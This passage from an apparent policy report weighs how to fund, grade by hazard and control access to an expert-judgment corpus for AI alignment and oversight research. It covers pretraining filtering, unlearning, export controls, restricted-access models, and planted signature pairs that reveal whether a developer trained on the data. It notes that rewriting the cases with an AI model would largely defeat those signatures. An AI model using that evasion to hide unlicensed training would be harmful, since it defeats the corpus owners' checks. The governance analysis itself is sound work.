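Retraining takes more effort, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that good data may become an attacker's main obstacle. They point to the cost of WMDP, which was fairly harmless by design, and suggest that hazardous material would be harder to produce. They also chose not to release the text they had filtered out. In the budget worked out earlier, 1,000 hard tasks with trusted answers cost $641,000, about three times as much as WMDP. If those tasks concerned dangerous pathogens, publishing them would give attackers free access to the kind of data that O'Brien and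 colleagues expect to be scarce.

Filtering seems to work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used ordinary medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one-thirtieth when they filtered whole documents. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exams but lost nothing noticeable in other subjects.

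The medical example also shows the problem with a broad filter, since a model that knows no medicine can't help the man with the ulcer. Li and colleagues ran into the same problem with unlearning. It cut one model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 65.5 percent to 29.3 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, but it also cut the model's score on a general virology test from 52.4 percent to 22.9 percent.

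Developers of some specialised biology models already leave viral data out of training. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and ESM3-open's developers excluded many viral proteins. Other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's abilities by training it on the excluded genomes, so the protection depends partly on how easily people can get the data.

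### What overseers would lose

Leaving dangerous subjects out entirely would also make AI systems harder to supervise. A company that wants to know whether its model gives dangerous advice needs someone who can recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues also used expert judgment in a safeguard, training one of their filters on expert-labelled documents. Zhang and colleagues think models are getting so good at these tasks that even human experts can no longer reliably evaluate them.

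Overseers therefore need help most in the fields where publishing that help is riskiest. This dilemma is less serious if oversight skills carry over from one subject to another. If a method that helps people catch errors in ordinary medicine also helps them catch errors in virology, researchers can do most of their work on harmless cases. Otherwise, good results on harmless cases will give false reassurance about dangerous ones.

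Researchers could check whether oversight results on harmless cases carry over to sensitive ones, the way Li and colleagues checked their questions. They would run the same oversight experiment on a public set of harmless cases and a small secret set of sensitive ones, both with specialists' answers. If debate beat consultancy by 10 points on the harmless cases and by about the same on the sensitive ones, a funder would have good grounds for publishing more harmless cases. If the advantage disappeared on the sensitive ones, oversight research would need its own sensitive data, stored securely.

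### Four ways to limit the danger

Leaving a field out of the dataset is the cheapest option and the safest for the public. But companies would still release models that answer questions in that field, and independent researchers would have no shared way to measure how well people supervise those models.

A project could instead collect verdicts without reasons. A bare verdict that an answer is unsafe reveals little on its own. But other researchers also need to see the answer, and an AI model's detailed reply to a dangerous question may be as hazardous as an expert's comments on it. A reward model fitted to 10,000 verdicts could also learn much of the judgment behind them. Dropping the reasons also makes the data less useful for training graders, since Ye and Benton's grader became outdated quickly when it learned from scores alone.

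A dataset can keep experts' reasons by using a harmless analogue of the dangerous subject, such as Hong and colleagues' harmless virus or Rathi and Radford's use of medicine. The analogue has to resemble the dangerous subject closely enough for the results to carry over, but the closer the resemblance, the more a model might learn about the dangerous subject from it. When Li and colleagues removed the knowledge behind their public questions from models, the models also did worse on the secret questions. Training on the public material might also improve performance on the secret material, though they didn't test this.

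In oversight experiments, a harmless analogue mainly has to be difficult in the same way as the dangerous task it replaces. Ten studies that all rely on the same unproven assumption would test reviewers just as well if they were about food spoilage instead of a pathogen, and a model trained on the food spoilage version would learn little about weapons.

In a secure facility, approved researchers could work with the real cases and take out only summary statistics, such as the share of errors that overseers caught. This is the only one of the four remedies that lets people directly study expert reasoning about dangerous subjects. But it is slow and expensive, and small groups would struggle most to use it. A leak could not be undone, so the facility should hold hundreds of carefully chosen cases, not tens of thousands.

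### Grading data by risk

Somebody has to decide which cases are dangerous enough for such treatment. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield and Berke, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for pathogen data. The level for each type of data depends on how much training on it would probably add to a model's dangerous abilities, and each level has its own technical restrictions. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, sets out data controls of this kind, which an international group of more than 100 researchers has endorsed. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the idea to the rules for sensitive health records and reports that most biological data would stay open.

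*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a framework from NTI|bio, a biosecurity organisation, that sets access to biological AI tools according to each tool's risk. Grading the data would better suit a government paying for expert judgments, because the government would control the data before any tool existed.

Expert reasons would need more careful risk grading than measurements, because a comment explaining why an experiment failed can be much riskier than one that only reports the failure. Reviewers would therefore have to read each item, as the WMDP team did. If 100 of 10,000 items were hazardous and each reviewer missed 10 percent of them, one reviewer would let 10 through, while two who made independent mistakes would let through only one on average. The second reviewer should come from a different organisation or specialty, so that the two are less likely to make the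 same mistakes.

Reviewers should also grade the collection as a whole, because a thousand individually harmless troubleshooting notes on one subject might add up to a training manual. The system would need a fast exception for outbreaks, when researchers trying to stop a new virus need data about it immediately.

### Export controls and classified information

Export rules cover information as well as goods. In the United States, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military items, and the Export Administration Regulations cover many civilian items with military uses. Both can treat sharing controlled technical information with a foreign national as an export, even in an American office. Permanent residents generally don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

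Vendors recruit experts all over the world, so a project might need a licence before a foreign specialist could read a controlled case, or before a foreign doctoral student could work with the specialists' answers. The funder would have to find out people's nationality before assigning them work, and it might lose the best-qualified reviewer for a case.

Export control rules generally exempt basic research that scientists are free to publish. Researchers who accept secrecy conditions can lose that exemption, so moving data into a secure facility may subject the data to export rules that didn't apply to the open version. DeBenedictis and colleagues expect export controls to apply to requests for the biology datasets they propose, and would restrict access for some users.

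Classification could shut out even more people. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, allows US officials to classify information that the government owns or that others produce for it. A government-funded dataset is therefore more exposed to classification than one that a company collects for itself. The order also covers collections of unclassified items that reveal something sensitive when combined. If officials classified a finished dataset, the experts who wrote it might need security clearance to read their own work, and most foreign alignment researchers could not see it.

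A funder should get an export-control and classification decision on a sample of cases before it hires hundreds of experts. WMDP went through legal review just before publication, which was reasonable for a $200,000 project but would be too late for a $20 million one.

### Which remedy suits which field

The best combination of remedies depends on how easily experts can separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge, and on how long the danger lasts.

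| Field | Publish with reasons | Keep in a secure facility | Do not collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Ordinary medical cases and harmless analogues | A small test set about dangerous pathogens | Reasons about making pathogens more harmful |
| Chemistry | Cases from industry and medicine, after specialist review | Verdicts on AI answers about toxic substances | Reasons about making or using weapons |
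| Cybersecurity | Software flaws that owners have fixed | Flaws that are still open | Working attacks on systems in use |

Li and colleagues think that some mainly offensive knowledge in biology, such as the history of weapons programmes, can be removed from models without much harm to medicine. That favours strict limits on a narrow set of subjects, with harmless analogues used wherever the real material isn't needed. A mistake could kill many people and could not be undone, so doubtful cases should be handled in the secure facility or not collected at all.

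Chemistry has the least evidence of the three fields. WMDP has only 412 chemistry questions, and neither study of novices covered chemistry. Li and colleagues decided against removing chemical knowledge from models because they weren't sure the benefit was worth the loss of general ability. Useful and harmful chemistry overlap heavily, so a funder should start with cases from a few industries and have specialists check them for material that would also help someone make a weapon. For questions about toxic substances, experts' verdicts without their reasons would be enough to test whether overseers notice dangerous answers.

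Keeping expert reasoning secret harms defenders more in cybersecurity than in biology or chemistry, because defenders need to know how attackers think. Programs can check many hacking tasks automatically, so developers can train models on them without expert reasoning, and publishing it would probably add less danger than it would in biology. The danger also fades faster as flaws are fixed, so a funder could withhold each case until the software's owner had fixed the flaw and most users had installed the update. Some machines never get updates, so cases about hospital equipment or power stations should stay secret for longer than cases about web browsers.

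## Who would get access, and who could use the data

Most of a public corpus would be safe enough to release outside the secure facility, so its funder would have to decide who may copy it. The decision would affect companies more than universities, because few universities could train a large model on the data.

### What each user could do with it

Testing a model costs far less than training one. At the prices Mechanize assumed, a university group could test a model once on each of 1,000 long tasks for $7,500, while a training run with 64 attempts at each task would cost $480,000. Short written cases are much cheaper. If a model answers the ulcer case in 2,000 tokens, one test would cost 3 cents at the same prices, and a training run with 64 attempts at each of 10,000 such cases would cost about $19,000, so an academic group could afford to train a small open model on them.

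| User | What it could do with the corpus | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Train and test their main models, and copy the methods | They already own a lot of similar data |
| Smaller and open-model developers | Train models, which anyone can use if the developer releases them | Less computing power |
| University groups | Test models, run oversight experiments, train small models on short cases | Money for computing and participants |
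| Government safety institutes | Test models before release and compare oversight methods | Too little computing power to train large models |
| Auditors | Test a client's model | They can only test, and need cases the client hasn't seen |
| Foreign laboratories | The same as domestic developers of their size | Computing power, and any rules on access |

In *A data pathway to building public AI*, Alek Tarkowski warns that public datasets mostly benefit large companies unless developers of public or open-source models are ready to use them, and that strict limits on access would reduce their value to the public. He also wants governments to pay for computing power and an open model. A smaller version for alignment research would give computing credits to groups that use the corpus, as the Alignment Project already does for its grant holders.

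Chinese laboratories have less computing power than American ones. Kyle Chan, in written testimony for a congressional hearing, attributes this to US export controls on chips and limited capital, and says start-ups are especially constrained. Good data would help these laboratories waste less of the computing power they have. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, Chinese developers reportedly buy the same training environments as OpenAI and Anthropic because they know those environments work. A public corpus with a published error rate would give them similar assurance for free. An independent audit would make the data more trustworthy for universities, but also more useful to foreign competitors.

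### Open release

The best argument for publishing everything is that nobody would need permission to use it. A graduate student without a famous supervisor could run an oversight experiment the same day. Outsiders could also find mistakes, as FutureHouse did in Humanity's Last Exam, and an access committee can't know in advance who will find them.

Open release can't be undone, and the cases stop being reliable tests of a model once the answers reach its training data. Benchmark publishers often add a distinctive string of characters so that developers can filter the file out of their training data, but this works only if every developer cooperates and nobody copies the cases without the string.

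Publication would also help every competitor at once, which matters most for the hard tasks with trusted answers.

### Allies only

A government could instead share the data only with friendly countries. The simplest argument for this is that taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for a rival's training data. Feng and Cao (2025), in *The race to create AI applications is creating demand for training data*, report that China already restricts its own data, requiring regulators' approval for any bulk export since 2024.

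Governments would first have to agree on who counts as an ally. In August 2026 a bipartisan group of US lawmakers asked for a "trusted countries list" for a related purpose, selling surveillance, cyber and AI technology to foreign intelligence agencies. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek China intelligence work ban*, they complained that the previous administration's proposed lists had left out several governments accused of spying on the United States or abusing human rights. Alignment researchers would also have disputes over a list of allies. The Alignment Project received applications from 42 countries, and a short list would exclude some of those applicants.

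A rule based on where a company is registered would be easy to evade. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* reports that OpenAI and Google legally supply AI to the Singapore arms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, although all three companies are on a Pentagon blacklist. An allies-only rule would therefore have to depend on who owns each user.

Then there are leaks. Suppose 200 groups hold copies and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking the data in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is

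1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87,

or 87 percent. With 20 groups it would be 18 percent. An allies-only corpus with many users would probably give its members a head start of a year or so, and a corpus that stayed secret would have too few users to justify the cost.

It is also unclear whether a government should keep safety data from rivals. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, call the safety of AI systems a public good, since people benefit from a safe system without paying for it. A dangerous failure in a Chinese system could hurt people anywhere, so data that helps its developers prevent one is worth sharing. This argument is strong for experimental methods, instructions and records of how well people perform tasks without AI help, but weak for hard tasks with trusted answers, which a rival would probably use to make its models more capable.

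### What Chinese developers already buy

Withholding a public corpus from Chinese laboratories would achieve little if they could buy similar data, and American vendors already sell it to them. ChinaTalk found at least nine vendors that do so. It obtained data showing that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. It also cites reports by Forbes and the research firm SemiAnalysis that Surge sells environments to Tencent, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. Another vendor, AfterQuery, reportedly gets half of its $100 million in annual revenue from Chinese customers.

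Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a Bosnian account of the Forbes investigation, says the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. The estimate comes from industry sources, and vendors declined to comment or said they don't name clients. It is hard to reconcile with the few company figures available. According to Forbes, China supplied 2 percent of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor's revenue for the whole first half was $614 million, so its sales to China were at most $12 million that quarter, or under $50 million a year at that rate. Adding AfterQuery's $50 million leaves about $400 million for Surge, Turing and the rest. Either some of them sell far more to China than Mercor does, or the $500 million estimate is too high.

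ChinaTalk points out that vendors want to sell their data widely and quickly because it loses value as models improve. Even under an exclusive contract, a vendor can learn from its mistakes on one customer's environment and avoid them when it builds a similar one for a competitor. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a policy group, notes that data companies can also learn which abilities a developer is trying to improve. A government that hired a vendor to write hidden test cases would face the same risk.

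Appen, a listed Australian data company, publishes firmer numbers. Its Chinese business took in $102.9 million in 2025, up 75 percent from 2024, according to Appen's *FY25 results and FY26 outlook* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it took in $76.2 million, compared with $43.7 million for the rest of the company (Appen, *H1 FY26 results*, 2026). Chief executive Ryan Kolln told Byron Kaye of Reuters that protectionism would increase demand for data and that Appen could "play on both sides". The revenue figures include ordinary labelling as well as expert work, so they don't show how much expert data Chinese developers buy.

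Almost no American law covers sales of training data to Chinese developers. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, says the Justice Department's rule against selling bulk data to China applies only to personal data. He wants the government to ban sales to listed Chinese developers and to make vendors find out who owns their other customers and what those customers will train. He thinks this is enforceable because vendors have only a few large customers, and because existing law pays whistleblowers, which could lead some of the industry's many thousands of contractors to report violations.

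*Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, objects that cutting these ties would raise costs on both sides. It also reports that Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, demanded that vendors stop working for China if they want US government contracts. A funder of public data could impose that condition on its own contractors without a new law.

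Dagher's ban would not cover datasets open to the general public, partly to avoid conflict with constitutional protection for speech. The decision about access therefore depends on whether sales are banned. While sales are legal, keeping $40 million of public data from laboratories that may spend $500 million a year on similar material makes little difference. If the government banned sales but published the corpus, the corpus could become one of the best legal sources of American expert data for Chinese developers.

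### Restricted access and its working models

Restricted access lets a funder share material that it couldn't publish. The funder knows who has the data, can set conditions and can cut off anyone who breaks them. Tested versions of this approach exist in medicine and official statistics.

To get genetic data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a researcher describes a project, and an official at the researcher's institution signs the application. A committee of NIH staff checks that the project fits what the patients agreed to. Approval lasts a year, and users promise not to identify anyone or pass the data on. Applicants generally need a permanent post at about the level of a professor. Since 2025 their institutions have had to meet a federal security standard, and the NIH has cut off institutions in China, Russia and four other countries.

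UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million volunteers, has a broader rule. Researchers from universities or companies in many countries can apply to use the data for health research in the public interest. They pay a fee and return their results for others to use. Most now work on Biobank's own cloud platform instead of downloading the data.

The strictest option is a secure research facility, such as the Secure Research Service at Britain's Office for National Statistics. It admits only trained, accredited researchers with approved projects, who work inside a controlled system. Staff check every table or chart before it leaves. They could not check a trained model this way, because nobody can tell whether it contains the physicians' answers by reading its billions of parameters. The NIH faced this problem with genetic data, and in 2025 it told users not to share generative AI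 models trained on that data, because the models could reveal it.

Restricted access tends to favour people with good connections. A permanent-post requirement like the NIH's would exclude many alignment researchers because they work at small non-profits or on their own. Restricted access also delays research. If approval takes three months and a model stays current for six, a researcher loses half the time when the result matters most.

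An access committee would also have a harder job in alignment than in genetics. The NIH can compare a project with the consent form that patients signed, but an alignment committee would have no such document to help it decide whether a project serves safety or capabilities. An applicant could honestly claim both.

### The public data trust

In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan and his co-authors proposed a more ambitious way to control access. They wanted to give the public bargaining power over AI companies, which train models on people's writing and keep most of the profit. A national trust, run by a board on the public's behalf, would collect the most important training data and license it to commercial developers. The proposal was not aimed at academic research.

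The trust would hold text from the internet and human feedback. To get the feedback, it would work with groups of data workers and with platforms such as Surge, which could offer each worker the option of placing their data in the trust. If the platforms refused, a government could require them to make the offer. A developer that wanted the data would have to accept several conditions:

- It would train only on data from the trust.
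- It would pay royalties on its revenue, which would support artists, others whose work the models use, and people who lose their jobs to AI.
- It might have to submit to audits and limit how people use the model, for example by offering it only through a service that caps the number of requests.
- It would let the trust check that it had kept its word.

Chan and colleagues spend much of the paper on those checks. To show that a developer had used the trust's data, the trust would plant secret pairs of inputs and replies in it. A model trained on the data should give the secret reply when given the matching input. To show that the developer had used nothing else, the trust would ask for saved copies of the model from different points in training, with a list of the data used between them. It would then rerun a few of those stretches of training and check whether it got the same model. Finally,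 the company supplying the computers would confirm that the model on sale had the same digital fingerprint as the one the trust had checked.

They admit that each check has gaps. A developer could train on the trust's data and its own together and still reproduce the secret replies. No method of choosing which stretches to repeat has a formal guarantee. The trust can do little if a developer runs its model on its own computers and shows nobody the final version. A commercial developer might pay a non-profit to train a model on forbidden data, though the trust might detect this once the developer sold the model.

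The trust would need a way to make companies join. Chan and colleagues suggest a law requiring companies to get the trust's permission before they train commercially on internet text, or a label for compliant models, like the Fair Trade mark on coffee. They also think some developers would be glad to leave data collection and its legal risks to someone else.

They worry that AI companies or governments could capture the board, and that model-written data could weaken its bargaining power. They suggest strict conflict-of-interest rules, independence like a central bank's, and a share of the royalties to fund the trust.

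The proposed trust would not work for an alignment corpus alone, because a $40 million collection gives its owner almost no leverage. The trust depends on controlling data that a company can't easily replace, but a developer that disliked the terms could buy similar tasks from a vendor, in a market for expert judgments worth billions of dollars a year.

Chan and colleagues would also have the trust pay for "safety-enhancing" data, such as preferences that make models less harmful, and publish it without the usual conditions. They reason that companies underinvest in such data, and that publishing it would help developers build safer systems and let outsiders find problems. So they favor restricting access to human feedback in general but openly releasing the part most relevant to alignment. The trust would decide which data qualifies, in consultation with experts and the public. The hard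 tasks in an alignment corpus would be difficult to classify, since they improve both safety and capability.

### Whether a safety-only licence could work

A licence that allows only safety research would not reliably keep the data from improving capabilities, because the same training can do both. A developer that trains a model on the ulcer case could truthfully say that it wants the model to stop giving dangerous advice about blood thinners, but the training would also make the model better at medicine and more valuable as a product. An inspector who saw every file could not separate the two purposes.

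The planted signatures could at least reveal that a developer had trained on the data. Suppose the corpus contains 20 invented clinics, each with an odd but harmless street address. When an inspector asks for the addresses, a model trained on the corpus gives each one correctly 30 percent of the time, and any other model does so 0.1 percent of the time. If she treats two or more correct addresses as evidence of training, she catches the trained model 99 percent of the time and wrongly accuses another model about once in 5,000 tests. But if the developer first had an AI model rewrite the cases, and this cut the trained model's rate to 1 percent per address, she would catch it less than 2 percent of the time.

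A licence also binds only the people who accept it. If a university leaks a copy, its funder can punish the university but may have no claim against a company that finds the file online. Enforcing a claim against a foreign developer would be even harder. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* describes a congressional investigation into concerns that Chinese companies copied the abilities of American models without permission. The allegations remain unproven, but the terms of service that forbid such copying evidently haven't removed the suspicion.

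A better licence would restrict actions instead of purposes. It could let anyone test any model on the data and train models that stay within a research project, but forbid training a model that the user sells or releases. Large companies would have some reason to obey, because an employee could report them and they want to stay on good terms with the governments that test their models. But this licence would also stop companies from using the data to make their products safer, which is one of the benefits supporters want. A separate paid licence could permit that use if the company published how the training changed the model's safety and general ability.

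### A mixed scheme

No single rule suits the whole corpus. Take the 10,000 hard tasks in the earlier budget, each settled by three experts at a total cost of about $19 million. A funder could divide them like this:

| Part | Cases | Who could use it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and samples | 500, plus all instructions, software and experimental designs | Anyone | None beyond crediting the source |
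| Main collection | 6,700 | Registered users | No passing on, and no training of released models without a paid licence |
| Held-out set | 2,500 | Nobody directly; the host runs the tests | Users see scores, not questions |
| Hazardous cases | 300 | Approved researchers in a secure facility | Staff check all results before they leave |

New cases would spend their first year in the held-out set, then move to the main collection. The host would publish cases once models had learned to solve them and they were no longer useful as tests. This would let researchers eventually see every ordinary case while keeping the hidden tests fresh.

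The host would have to protect the held-out set, because testing a company's model through its normal online service sends the company the questions. The host could require the company to promise not to store them, but running the model on computers the company can't see into would be better.

Registration should be quick. A user would give a name, an institution and a one-page plan, and the host would reply within ten working days. Independent researchers could apply with a reference from any registered group. The host would judge institutions and their owners, not individuals' nationalities, and would publish a list of users and the reasons for each refusal. The funding governments would decide in advance whether laboratories in rival countries could register. Those laboratories could use the open part either way.

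A board with fixed terms should set the rules and hear appeals. No AI company or minister should be able to approve or block a particular applicant. A separate panel of specialists would decide which cases were hazardous. Companies could advise both bodies, since they know how developers use data, but they shouldn't vote on who may test their models.

Managing access would be fairly cheap. If 300 groups applied in a year and each application took three hours of staff time, the total would be 900 hours, about half of one person's working year. At the Linguistic Data Consortium's rates, 200 universities and 20 companies would pay a total of $960,000 a year, enough for the host to waive the fee for small groups. The host would need a grant for the secure facility, or space in an existing one.

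Replacing old cases would cost much more. If a quarter of them need replacing each year, as guessed earlier, the host would need 2,500 new cases a year at about $1,900 each, or $4.8 million. Over ten years it would spend $48 million, two and a half times the cost of the original collection. Royalties could cover this in principle, since 0.1 percent of $5 billion in revenue is $5 million, but the corpus would give the host too little leverage to demand them. The government would have to pay, and it should commit the money before collection starts.

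It should also decide what happens if a later government stops paying. The founding agreement could require the host to publish all the ordinary cases two years after funding ends, and to transfer the hazardous ones to a government body that can keep them secure or destroy them.
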